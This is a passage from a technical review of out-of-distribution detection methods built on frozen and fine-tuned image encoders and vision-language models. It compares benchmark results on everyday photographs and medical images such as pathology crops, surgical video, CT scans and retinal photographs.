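Neither route needs OOD examples in principle, but some methods use them for tuning. The original Mahalanobis detector combined scores from several layers of the network, and *Igeood* explains that it learned how to weight these scores from a mixture of ID and OOD images. Keser and colleagues call their method unsupervised, yet they set its decision threshold with a few ID and OOD samples. Their AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on this threshold, but it would matter in a car that encounters a kind of shift missing from the samples. Sun and colleagues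 avoid this problem by setting the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass.

In their survey, Miyai and colleagues call a method "zero-shot" if it uses no in-distribution images in training or inference. Such a method can still train on other data, as CLIPN does, or use lists of negative labels. Its encoder may also have seen similar images in pretraining.

Even MCM needs some ID images in practice, because Ming and colleagues choose its threshold in the same way as Sun and colleagues, from a sample of ID data. The sample has to be reasonably large, since in a small sample a few high-scoring images can move the threshold. With three or more classes, the temperature may need tuning too, and both *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* and Ju and colleagues say the best value depends on the dataset.

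Class names also define "normal" more loosely than images do. Clear-weather street scenes contain information about the camera, the light and the weather, so a distance score can flag a foggy image even if every object in it is familiar. The words "car" and "pedestrian" contain none of this information, so if CLIP recognises a car in the fog, MCM should accept the image, even in a monitor meant to report fog.

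## What did large pretrained encoders achieve on everyday photographs?

The hope that large pretrained encoders could detect near shifts comes largely from *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021). The paper used CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. This is a near shift because the two sets share no classes but both contain animals and vehicles. On this pair, the best earlier detector had an AUROC of about 85%, although several earlier detectors reached almost 99% when the OOD images were house numbers.

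Fort and colleagues started with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, pretrained on the 14 million labelled pictures of ImageNet-21k. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on CIFAR-100 and computed the Mahalanobis distance on the resulting features. This raised the AUROC to 96%, the same score they got when they sorted the images by eye.

This result came from a fine-tuned encoder, not from frozen features. In the paper's plots, the encoder already separated the known classes before fine-tuning, but known and unknown images did not get clearly different novelty scores. Pretraining on a large dataset wasn't enough by itself, either. A convolutional network (an older design) with the same pretraining and fine-tuning reached only 82%, and a larger one reached 90%. DINO, pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned, reached 89%.

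Two further experiments suggest that the usual scores missed some of the useful information in pretrained features. With ten example images from each OOD class, a simple classifier on the transformer's features reached 95.7% without fine-tuning the encoder. CLIP had an AUROC of 69.5% when given only the CIFAR-100 class names, and 94.7% when Fort and colleagues added the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Miyai and colleagues credit the CLIP experiment with introducing zero-shot OOD detection, although it needed the names of the unfamiliar classes.

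### Detection from class names alone

MCM removed that requirement. Ming and colleagues tested it with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the ID set and with plants, indoor and outdoor scenes, and textures as OOD images. The average AUROC was 90.8% with a smaller CLIP model and 91.5% with a larger one, compared with 90.1% for MOS, which requires training on ImageNet. Training a linear classifier on the larger model's features still helped, reaching 93.5% with the energy score.

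Average FPR95 rose with the number of ImageNet classes, from 0.3% with ten classes to 2.6% with 20, 33% with 100 and 43% with all 1,000. The OOD images were the same plants, scenes and textures throughout, and these are very different from the objects on almost any short list. The low rates with few classes may therefore not carry over to a clinic with two or three diagnoses.

Ming and colleagues also tried a harder test, with ten ImageNet classes as ID and 20 similar ones as OOD, such as dogs against wolves. MCM reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 85.6% for the Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image features. So class names can work on near shifts, at least when both the known and unknown classes have names that appear in many captions.

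### Better encoders and better scores

Adaloglou and colleagues compared 25 encoders without fine-tuning them. The CLIP models ranged from the original ones to ViT-G, which has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on two billion image–text pairs. The other encoders included DINO and ordinary classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. The study's nearest-neighbour score required neither labels nor class names.

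They also measured how accurately each encoder's features classified ID images, using the 20 nearest neighbours. Among the CLIP models, a linear fit on this accuracy explained more than 92% of the variation in detection AUROC on each of four benchmarks. If the relationship holds elsewhere, a hospital could choose an encoder by testing candidates on its own labelled images, without any OOD examples. The correlation is less surprising than it looks, because both measurements use nearest neighbours in the same feature space and larger CLIP models tend to do better overall.

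The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of encoder. These are the AUROCs for the same frozen ViT-G model on two benchmarks. The second benchmark uses NINCO as its OOD set. NINCO has 5,879 images, which people checked to make sure none shows an ImageNet class.

| Score | What it uses | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | ImageNet vs NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Labelled ID images | 73.1% | 81.5% |
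| Nearest neighbour | Unlabelled ID images | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| MCM, as reproduced by Adaloglou and colleagues | Class names | 94.2% | 83.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Labelled ID images | 96.3% | 89.3% |

On the CIFAR test, relative Mahalanobis distance without fine-tuning matched the 96% that Fort and colleagues reported. Plain Mahalanobis distance scored 23 points lower on the same features. Detection using class names also scored far above the 69.5% that Fort and colleagues got with a much smaller CLIP model.

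### DINOv2 against CLIP

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen encoders of similar size, again with ImageNet as the ID set. DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.3% on the plants, scenes and textures, but only 8.9% on two supposedly harder sets, NINCO and ImageNet-O. For SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, the two averages were 54.2% and 77.2%, even with the best of four scores.

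Oddly, DINOv2 did better on the harder sets. Faulty labels may be part of the reason. Adaloglou and colleagues report a class overlap of almost 60% between ImageNet and Places, one of the two scene collections, so a detector that accepts a Places image as in-distribution may well be right but still be marked wrong. Overlap between the test images and DINOv2's pretraining data could also have helped it.

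Zhao and colleagues ran a second comparison on Open Images, a large photograph collection, with 1,000 random classes as ID. One OOD set contained another 1,000 random classes, and the other, a fine-grained set, contained only classes from the same broader categories as the ID classes. On the fine-grained set, DINOv2 with nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 17.2%, compared with 29.9% for the best CLIP-based method and 45.0% for plain MCM.

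The 29.9% is the result for LSN, which learns negative prompts, rather than for CLIP's image features. The comparison included no nearest-neighbour result for CLIP, so the figures don't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the score. DINOv2's FPR95 rose to 54.3% when the score was the confidence of a classifier on top of its features. In AUROC, DINOv2 and LSN were nearly equal, at 96.4% and 95.8%.

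Zhao and colleagues attribute DINOv2's advantage to its training objective, since predicting hidden patches requires visual detail that a caption would leave out. But detection suffered on some ImageNet classes, which they picked out by low classification accuracy, because DINOv2's features for them overlapped too much. They suspect that these classes were rare in the pretraining data, which fits the correlation that Adaloglou and colleagues found. Detection may therefore also suffer on datasets made up entirely of rare kinds of images.

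### Tests that divide one dataset

By 2024, many detectors did very well on the standard tests. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, argued that these tests had become too easy because the ID and OOD images came from different datasets, so a detector could rely on differences in visual style as well as content. Their benchmark, OODDB, instead draws both from the same dataset by randomly splitting its classes into known and unknown. It covers textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and common objects.

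DINOv2 was still the best frozen encoder, but its average AUROC was only 79.8%, compared with 92.5% on the older far test. Its FPR95 was 66.7%, so it accepted two out of three unfamiliar images. MCM did well on common objects but poorly on textures, aerial images and car models. CLIP's image features worked much better than its class names on these tests.

The ranking changed when the reference images differed in style from the test images, for example paintings instead of clip art. MCM, which uses no reference images, had an AUROC of 81.7%, compared with about 72% for DINOv2. Here the detector had to accept known objects in the new style, so ignoring style helped.

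Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the ID images raised its AUROC within a single dataset from 79.8% to 88.6%. On the older far test, the fine-tuned model reached at most 90.4%, below the frozen model's 92.5%. Someone who relied on the older test would have rejected fine-tuning, even though it helped considerably with near shifts.

Jung, Dipnall and colleagues (2024), in *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score*, divided 11 datasets in the same way and also tested CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against each other. MCM's average AUROC was 71.0% on these 13 near tests, compared with 90.8% on the usual far tests. Ming and colleagues used four of the same ID datasets, but with all the classes as ID rather than half. Both groups used a CLIP model of the same size and a temperature of 1.

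| ID dataset | OOD: plants, scenes and textures (Ming and colleagues) | OOD: the other half of the same dataset (Jung and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 99.9% | 62.9% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 99.6% | 77.3% |
| Dishes | 99.4% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet | 90.8% | 78.4% |

Car models were the easiest ID set in the far test, where the detector only had to distinguish cars from other things, but became the hardest. MCM's AUROC on satellite images was 51.0%, barely better than guessing. On aircraft types it was 28.1%, which means the detector usually scored unfamiliar aircraft as more familiar than known ones. Reversing the score would have given 71.9%, but knowing to do so requires OOD examples.

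Jung and colleagues proposed a score of their own, the contrastive logit score (CLS). It takes a learned prompt, removes the class name, and subtracts the image's similarity to what remains:

CLS(x) = maxₖ cos(v, pₖ) − β cos(v, p₀)

Here v is the image vector, pₖ is the prompt with class name k, and p₀ is the prompt without a name. A high value means the image is familiar. The subtraction is meant to remove the part of the match common to all aircraft. The method sets β from a few ID images so that the result is uncorrelated with cos(v, p₀).

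With 16 training images per class, CLS and GL-MCM had similar AUROCs on far shifts (97.7% and 98.1%) but differed by about six points on near shifts (87.1% and 80.9%). Testing only on far shifts would have missed this gap and put GL-MCM slightly ahead. Not all of the gap is due to the scoring method, because the prompts also changed. Both methods used prompts from LoCoOp in the far test, but CLS used prompts from another method, PromptSRC, in the near test. In a separate comparison using LoCoOp's prompts, CLS averaged 81.7% on near shifts, close to GL-MCM's 80.9%.

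### What to expect in clinics and on roads

These results support the expectation that far shifts are easy to detect. On near shifts, detectors should succeed only partly, missing many OOD images at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. A distance score on DINOv2 features should generally do better than a score based on class names, and an encoder that classifies the ID images accurately should also detect OOD images well. Class names should help most when the detector is supposed to accept images from a new scanner or images taken in fog.

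Even this modest prediction may fail in a clinic that has only two or three classes. An encoder that separates 1,000 kinds of object must represent many visual differences, some of which will probably also distinguish an unfamiliar object. Accuracy at separating healthy eyes from those with retinopathy is much weaker evidence that an encoder can detect glaucoma. Relative Mahalanobis, the best score in the comparison by Adaloglou and colleagues, also depends on having many classes. The means of 100 classes can differ along up to 99 directions, but the means of two differ along only one, so glaucoma would have to show up in the direction that separates healthy eyes from retinopathy.

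The differences to be detected in medical and driving images may also be smaller than any in these tests. Early glaucoma changes a small part of the retina, and a crate on the road may cover a tiny fraction of the image, while two car models differ in shape over much of the picture. Most of the photographs above have one main subject, but a single vector for a street scene has to represent the road, the buildings and the traffic as well as the crate.

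Finally, the poor results on satellite images suggest that encoders could also struggle with medical scans, which look unlike most web photographs. This is less of a concern for driving images, at least with DINOv2, because its pretraining data included millions of street scenes. Retinal photographs and MRI scans are more likely to resemble the rare categories on which Zhao and colleagues saw DINOv2's features fail.

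## Do frozen image features detect near shifts in medical images?

OpenMIBOOD, the benchmark of 14 medical datasets, provides a baseline to compare frozen features against, because the detectors tested on it rely on the classifier they monitor. Gutbrod and colleagues trained one classifier for each of three tasks and tested 24 post-hoc detection methods on each classifier. Post-hoc methods work on a finished classifier without retraining it.

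| Benchmark | The classifier's task | Covariate-shifted ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Find dividing cells in breast cancer tissue | Other scanners | Six other cancers, in humans and dogs | Cervical cells; breast cells drawn out with a needle |
| PhaKIR | Name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps; cataract surgery |
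| OASIS-3 | Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI | Another scanner; another MRI setting | Strokes; tumours; CT scans | Heart and abdomen MRI |

MIDOG is the most important benchmark here because several later papers tested frozen encoders on it. Its in-distribution (ID) data are 2,328 crops of 50 × 50 pixels from 50 images of breast tissue. Each crop shows a dividing cell, a non-dividing lookalike, or neither.

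Gutbrod and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, or on videos for the brain scans, and fine-tuned every layer. The classifiers were decent but not excellent, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 82% on MIDOG, 80% on PhaKIR and 74% on OASIS-3. These are the near-OOD AUROCs of eight of the 24 methods, in per cent:

| Score | What it uses | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
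|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | Features | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 |
| Subspace residual | Features | 65.78 | 76.99 | 96.70 |
| Mahalanobis, one late layer | Features | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | 52.23 | 67.73 | 71.69 |
| ViM (residual plus energy) | Both | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 |
| Maximum softmax | Confidence | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 |
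| Energy | Confidence | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 |

The all-layer version of the Mahalanobis distance has an unfair advantage because it learns its layer weights from OOD examples. It also relies heavily on changes of scanner and staining, scoring 99% on a MIDOG domain that has them and 72% on one that doesn't. Relative Mahalanobis did worse than the plain version on all three benchmarks. This is consistent with the earlier concern that it needs many classes, since these classifiers have only two to seven.

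An AUROC of around 62% is of little practical use. On MIDOG, a nearest-neighbour detector set to catch 95% of near-OOD images would also flag 88% of ID images, averaged over the seven near-OOD domains. This figure, which the benchmark calls FPR95, must be the share of ID images flagged by mistake, because the values for single MIDOG datasets are multiples of 1/251 and the ID test set has 251 images. The benchmark's description of FPR95 doesn't match these values, since it describes a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

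Far shifts weren't always easier to detect than near ones. On PhaKIR, the AUROC of the late-layer Mahalanobis distance fell from 76% on other instruments to 51% on polyps and cataract surgery, and that of nearest neighbours fell from 55% to 38%. Evidently, a shift that looks large to a person can be small in the features of a network trained to recognise a few surgical instruments.

### Why features did better than confidence

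Averaged over all methods of each type, feature-based scores beat confidence-based ones by 10 points on MIDOG, 21 on PhaKIR and 40 on OASIS-3. Confidence-based scores rely on the classifier being less confident on unfamiliar images, and Gutbrod and colleagues found that it often wasn't. When the PhaKIR classifier labelled a frame "grasper" (a kind of surgical forceps), its average confidence was 79% on ID frames and 94% on frames from robotic surgery on pigs, which contained different instruments. Confidence-based methods had an average AUROC of 34% on the pig surgery, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In the brain benchmark, the classifier's outputs for "normal" were nearly the same for stroke scans as for ID scans.

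On ImageNet, by contrast, confidence-based methods did better than feature-based ones. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Medical images vary less, with a standard deviation in pixel intensity of about 0.15 on MIDOG and PhaKIR, compared with 0.23 on ImageNet. Medical datasets also have few classes, so their ID features may form compact clusters that are easy to measure distances from. The number of classes seems the more convincing explanation, because it also limits how much information confidence scores can carry. A two-class softmax reduces the image to one number, the difference between the two class scores, while 1,000 outputs contain much more information.

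Feature-based scores can only use information that the network kept in its features. The PhaKIR classifier based its decisions mostly on the part of the frame with the instrument, so smoke elsewhere in the frame probably had little effect on its features. The pig-surgery frames also lay close to the graspers in feature space, and a distance score can't correct for that. An encoder that was never trained on the instrument task has not been trained to ignore the rest of the frame.

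### MaRS: a distance on reconstruction errors

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, tested this idea with a frozen encoder and a new score. Their main encoder is ViT-S, a small vision transformer trained on labelled general images. It turns each image into 384 features. MaRS, short for Mahalanobis Residual Scoring, then takes four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on the ID features. This small network compresses the feature vector f to 128 numbers and then tries to rebuild it as f̂. Training minimises the squared error ‖f − f̂‖².
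2. Compute the residual r = f − f̂ for each ID image, and the covariance matrix Σ of these residuals.
3. For a new image, compute its residual in the same way.
4. Score the residual by its Mahalanobis distance:

S(f) = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

The autoencoder learns only the patterns that occur in ID features, so it should reconstruct familiar vectors well and make larger or unusual errors on unfamiliar ones. The method needs no class labels, and users can set a threshold from ID data alone, for example at the score that 95% of ID validation images stay below.

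Earlier detectors of this kind used the length of the residual, which weights errors in all directions equally. MaRS instead gives the most weight to errors in directions where the autoencoder is usually accurate.

MaRS is similar to older methods. If its autoencoder were linear, it would keep the 128 directions with the most variance, and MaRS would become a Mahalanobis distance over the other 256. Kamoi and Kobayashi's partial sum over low-variance directions works the same way. Unlike these linear versions, MaRS can also model curved patterns in the ID features.

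Di Salvo and colleagues checked whether unfamiliar images stand out in the low-variance directions. On MIDOG, fewer than a third of the directions held over 90% of the residual variance. For each direction, they divided the average squared residual of OOD images by that of ID images. This ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the others. However, the OOD images were the needle-drawn breast cells. These are a far shift on which every distance score was already nearly perfect, so the check doesn't show where a near shift appears.

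The full comparison covers three types of image. In the X-ray test, the ID images show adults and the OOD images show children. In the skin test, the ID images show lesions that don't come from pigment-producing cells, and the OOD images show lesions that do, such as moles and melanomas. The figures are AUROCs in per cent:

| Score | MIDOG, new scanner | MIDOG, near | MIDOG, far | Chest X-ray, children | Skin lesions |
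|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 46.71 | 48.93 | 62.73 | 71.63 | 48.99 |
| ODIN | 45.53 | 48.98 | 63.44 | 71.63 | 55.20 |
| ViM | 45.84 | 47.02 | 76.27 | 59.26 | 58.43 |
| Autoencoder, plain length | 86.48 | 77.80 | 99.87 | 92.73 | 50.90 |
| One-class SVM | 87.68 | 81.21 | 99.89 | 91.80 | 49.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.92 | 80.10 | 99.95 | 90.55 | 57.42 |
| Subspace residual | 92.09 | 82.92 | 100.00 | 92.90 | 57.25 |
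| Mahalanobis++ | 92.56 | 83.80 | 99.99 | 93.09 | 57.24 |
| MaRS | 93.43 | 83.43 | 99.98 | 94.00 | 59.24 |

ODIN is a version of maximum softmax that slightly alters the image before scoring it.

Scaling the residual by its covariance clearly helped, raising the autoencoder's near-OOD AUROC on MIDOG from 78% to 83%. MaRS's advantage over Mahalanobis++ is much less certain. It was 0.7 points better on average but 0.4 points worse on the near shifts. Di Salvo and colleagues report that the overall difference is statistically significant across three runs of five tests. But Mahalanobis++ gives the same result in every run, so there are only five separate comparisons, and MaRS won three. With only five pairs, the usual two-sided version of their statistical test couldn't reach significance even if MaRS had won all five.

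The skin lesion results matter more for near shifts than the ranking of the scores does. The best AUROC was 59%, and several methods were no better than guessing. Both groups of lesions come from the same collection, HAM10000, so differences between cameras and hospitals should help a detector less than in the other tests. The ID set was also small and varied, with 1,535 training images of several kinds of lesion, which makes it hard to learn what is normal. A dermatology clinic might well face both problems.

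### Fine-tuned against frozen features

Five of the scores in the table above also appear in OpenMIBOOD, if the two papers' slightly different versions of the Mahalanobis distance are left aside. With those included, the AUROCs on MIDOG were as follows:

| Score | Near, fine-tuned | Near, frozen | Far, fine-tuned | Far, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 61.63 | 80.10 | 90.18 | 99.95 |
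| Subspace residual | 65.78 | 82.92 | 92.35 | 100.00 |
| Mahalanobis (Mahalanobis++ when frozen) | 63.21 | 83.80 | 90.91 | 99.99 |
| Maximum softmax | 55.90 | 48.93 | 80.91 | 62.73 |
| ODIN | 61.37 | 48.98 | 85.08 | 63.44 |
| ViM | 62.67 | 47.02 | 84.78 | 76.27 |

With frozen features, the three distance scores gained 17 to 21 points on near shifts. Maximum softmax, ODIN and ViM, which all depend on a classifier's outputs, got worse. With the frozen encoder, those outputs came from a single linear layer trained on top of it.

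The 18-point gap in AUROC is probably too large to come from differences in the test data. Di Salvo and colleagues used OpenMIBOOD's splits but don't state their crop size, and such details do vary between papers that follow the benchmark. For example, *CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical vision-language models, used 513 ID test images instead of 251. Its 1,815 calibration images and 513 test images add up to the benchmark's 2,328, so the study probably combined the benchmark's validation and test sets. That could shift an AUROC, but only slightly.

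The choice of settings doesn't explain the gap either, since it favoured the fine-tuned network. Gutbrod and colleagues chose each method's settings using near-OOD validation images, while Di Salvo and colleagues used default settings for nearest neighbours. The number of features may have hurt the Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned network. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its late layer, more than the number of training images, so the covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse. But nearest neighbours, which don't need a covariance matrix, improved by almost as much.

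The two networks still differ in more than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned one is a ResNet-50, and the frozen one is a vision transformer with different pretraining. The cleanest comparison would test the same network on MIDOG before and after fine-tuning, but neither paper reports this.

Results from other frozen encoders make a fluke less likely. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) applied the Mahalanobis distance to the image features of three frozen CLIP-type models. Their published error rates are consistent with an ID test set of 251 images, the size used in the original benchmark. The last column shows the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of near-OOD images.

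| Features | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | ID images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 63.2% | 90.9% | 84% |
| Frozen CLIP | 88.1% | 100.0% | 30% |
| Frozen SigLIP2 | 80.8% | 99.4% | 45% |
| Frozen MetaCLIP2 | 87.8% | 100.0% | 28% |

This is a large improvement, but a detector that flags more than a quarter of ordinary images would still be a nuisance in a laboratory. The frozen features also classified images about as well as the fine-tuned network did. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean, again by Mahalanobis distance, was 81% to 84% accurate, while the fine-tuned network had an F1 score of 82%.

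The choice of distance also mattered, as it did on everyday photographs. With the original CLIP, the plain distance to the nearest class mean had a near-OOD AUROC of 60%, compared with 88% for the Mahalanobis distance. ReMaD (Reduced-rank Mahalanobis Distance) drops the directions in which ID features vary least, on the theory that they mostly contain noise, but this raised near-OOD AUROCs by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. MaRS emphasises those low-variance directions instead and did about as well as the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, so the near shifts in MIDOG give little support for either dropping or emphasising them.

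### Freezing, scale or the choice of layer

Scale doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gain. The small ViT-S had a near-OOD AUROC of 83.8%, higher than SigLIP2's and only about four points below those of the other two models, which are larger and were trained on far more images. If scale were the main cause, ViT-S should have scored much closer to the fine-tuned ResNet-50.

Freezing is a plausible cause. Fine-tuning a network to distinguish three kinds of cell rewards it for discarding unhelpful features, including signs of another cancer. Yet Cappio Borlino and colleagues found that fine-tuning DINOv2 helped with near shifts in everyday images. The number of classes may again explain the difference, since a network needs more visual detail to separate dozens of textures or car models than to separate three kinds of cell.

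Fine-tuning may also have removed the information only from the last layers. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, used the same fine-tuned network designs as OpenMIBOOD but took features from layers throughout each network. Their method, PRISM, works as follows:

1. Average each layer's features over the image, scale the result to unit length, and join the vectors of all layers into one.
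2. Find the 512 directions in which the ID images vary most.
3. Multiply the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of whatever lies outside them.

Unlike the all-layer Mahalanobis distance, PRISM needs no OOD examples. Its average AUROC on MIDOG was 92.0%, compared with 76.2% for nearest neighbours on the late layer. On PhaKIR the improvement was larger, from 51.1% to 92.6%. The MIDOG averages combine near, far and "extreme" shifts. If the three groups count equally, as Krumpl and colleagues describe, PRISM's near-OOD AUROC must be at least 76%, because it cannot exceed 100% on the other two. PRISM may therefore provide at least 14 of the 18 points that nearest neighbours gained from frozen features, without replacing the network.

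Some of the near-OOD gain from frozen features in MIDOG probably comes from recognising the equipment, since five of the seven near-OOD domains also involve a different scanner or staining procedure. When only the scanner changed, the nearest-neighbour AUROC rose from 58% with fine-tuned features to 91% with frozen ones, a larger gain and a higher score than on the near shifts. The 57% on skin lesions may be closer to what nearest neighbours can do when the equipment provides little information.

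### Lung scans and the value of OOD examples

The most accurate near-OOD results on CT scans come from RF-Deep, a detector trained partly on OOD images. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) introduces it for a network that outlines lung tumours in three-dimensional CT scans. Such a network tends to outline something tumour-like even if the patient has a different disease, and RF-Deep uses these mistaken outlines to detect OOD scans.

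The network first marks suspected tumours. RF-Deep then cuts out four blocks of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) around the marked places, each with a random offset. It averages the encoder's features over each block at five depths of the network, giving 1,488 numbers per block. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees estimates how likely each block is to be OOD, and the scan's score is the average over its blocks.

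The encoder was pretrained on 10,432 CT scans, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 317 lung cancer scans before freezing it to train and use the detector. The ID test set had 140 lung cancer scans from a different collection. The near-OOD scans showed blood clots in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) or were chest scans of patients who had tested negative for COVID-19. The far-OOD scans showed kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas.

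For comparison, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also computed the Mahalanobis distance on the same features, without OOD examples. In a further test, they trained the forest on three of the OOD datasets and tested it on the fourth. The table gives AUROCs:

| OOD scans | Shift | Mahalanobis, no OOD examples | RF-Deep, examples from the same dataset | RF-Deep, examples from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
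| Pulmonary embolism | Near | 87.3% | 95.8% | 91.2% |
| COVID-negative | Near | 84.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |
| Kidney cancer | Far | 99.2% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Healthy pancreas | Far | 99.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Only the Mahalanobis column is comparable with MaRS or the nearest-neighbour results. The Mahalanobis detector again catches nearly all far shifts but misses many near ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID scans, it also accepts 45% of the embolism scans and 59% of the COVID-negative ones. With examples from the same dataset, RF-Deep reduced these shares to 15% and 26%.

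Most of that gain comes from the examples rather than the forest. A linear classifier with the same examples reached AUROCs of 92.8% and 92.4% on the two near shifts. As few as 20 ID and 20 OOD scans gave an average AUROC above 90% across the four datasets, and a hospital could plausibly collect that many.

A hospital can't collect examples of a disease it doesn't expect. The last column comes closest to that situation, and there RF-Deep accepted 26% of the embolism scans and 43% of the COVID-negative ones. This test is still somewhat easier than the real situation, because the training examples included the other set of chest scans. The forest could also have learned to recognise each collection's scanners and settings instead of its diseases. Detecting the near shifts depended most on features from early encoder stages, which would fit that explanation, but those stages also represent fine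 texture that a disease might change.

RF-Deep also works only if the tumour network marks at least one region as tumour. The network did so in almost 90% of the OOD scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest treating the rest as a warning that the scan may be OOD, since every ID patient has a tumour.

### DINO features on X-rays, retinas and brain scans

There is less direct evidence on the DINO family. Di Salvo and colleagues compared small and medium versions of DINOv3 with ordinary vision transformers, but only on chest X-rays and skin lesions. MaRS beat Mahalanobis++ with nearly every encoder. Mahalanobis++ generally got worse as the number of features rose from 384 to 768, probably because the larger covariance matrix is harder to estimate, while MaRS's performance changed little. A larger encoder can therefore make a detector worse when ID images are scarce. The X-ray test compares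 adults with children, so the skin lesions are this study's only test of DINOv3 on a new disease.

Three-dimensional scans pose an extra problem for these encoders. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan left out DINOv2 because it processes one slice at a time and so loses information about how structures continue between slices. The strong results on brain MRI in OpenMIBOOD come from a network that processes the whole volume, so we can't infer from them how well DINO features would perform.

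There is some indirect evidence for retinal images. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) compared medical images using the features of 22 frozen encoders, including DINOv2 and four sizes of DINOv3. For each image showing a given disease, it identified the five nearest images with the disease and the five nearest without it. The image counts as discordant if the neighbours without the disease are more similar to it on average. Both groups are the same size and come from images acquired in the same way, so features that contain no information about the disease would give a discordance rate of 50%.

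On 12 findings in chest X-rays, the share of diseased images that lay closer to images without the finding ranged from 28% for the best encoder to 46% for the worst, so the neighbourhoods reflect the disease to some extent. The rates were lowest for tumours in tissue samples, which fits the good results on MIDOG. For glaucoma, the median encoder's rate was close to 50%, so an eye with glaucoma was about as likely to lie closer to healthy eyes as to diseased ones.

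Discordance doesn't measure OOD detection, because a diseased image could have no other diseased images nearby and still be far enough from every healthy one for a nearest-neighbour detector to flag it. But the glaucoma result is a bad sign for the retinopathy clinic in the earlier example, whose detector would have to detect glaucoma from distances alone. The frozen features contain some information about glaucoma, since linear classifiers trained on them recognised it better than chance, but those classifiers learned from labelled examples of glaucoma, which the clinic's detector wouldn't have.

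## Can medical vision-language models spot unfamiliar images from class names alone?

A clinic with a list of diagnoses but no reference images could use MCM with a medical vision-language model. So far this has worked poorly on near shifts. It isn't safe on far shifts either, because changing the prompt can make ordinary photographs score as more familiar than chest X-rays.

The main evidence comes from Ju and colleagues, who built the retinal test described earlier and similar ones for radiology and pathology:

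| Specialty | ID classes | Semantic shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmology | Healthy retina; diabetic retinopathy | Glaucoma; age-related macular degeneration | Ultra-wide-field images |
| Radiology | Normal chest X-ray; pneumonia | COVID-19 pneumonia | CT scans |
| Pathology | Benign lung tissue; adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma, another lung cancer | Colon tissue |

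Each test has 300 ID images, 300 images with a semantic shift and 300 with a covariate shift (204 for the retina), plus 300 ImageNet photographs as the far shift. The benchmark counts covariate-shifted images as OOD. Ju and colleagues call this full-spectrum detection, although Yang and colleagues had proposed that name for detectors that treat such images as ID.

The benchmark compares general-purpose models with specialists that each cover a single medical field. The general-purpose models are the original CLIP and three models trained on many kinds of medical image: BioMedCLIP, PMC-CLIP (trained on biomedical documents) and UniMedCLIP. UniMedCLIP was trained on over 5.3 million image–text pairs covering six types of imaging, including X-rays, pathology slides and retinal photographs (*UniMed-CLIP*, 2024). The specialists are FLAIR for eyes, MedCLIP for radiology and QuiltNet for pathology.

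### Results with plain class names

These are the AUROCs (%) on the retinal test, with MCM as the score. The first column measures how well each model distinguishes healthy eyes from those with retinopathy, and the other three measure out-of-distribution detection.

| Model | Classification | New diseases | Ultra-wide-field | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 99.8 |
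| BioMedCLIP | 68.1 | 46.0 | 47.1 | 22.1 |
| PMC-CLIP | 52.4 | 47.0 | 31.9 | 81.0 |
| UniMedCLIP | 79.6 | 69.2 | 95.9 | 82.8 |
| FLAIR | 94.3 | 53.9 | 42.4 | 76.4 |

FLAIR was by far the best classifier but hardly better than guessing at spotting the new diseases. *PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) reused this test and lists an FPR95 of 90% for the new diseases.

A lack of training images can't explain this, because the model was trained on glaucoma images even though the prompts omit glaucoma. In *A Foundation Language-Image Model of the Retina (FLAIR)*, Silva-Rodríguez, Chakor and colleagues (2023) assembled 38 datasets with 288,307 images. The largest dataset has 101,442 photographs labelled for glaucoma.

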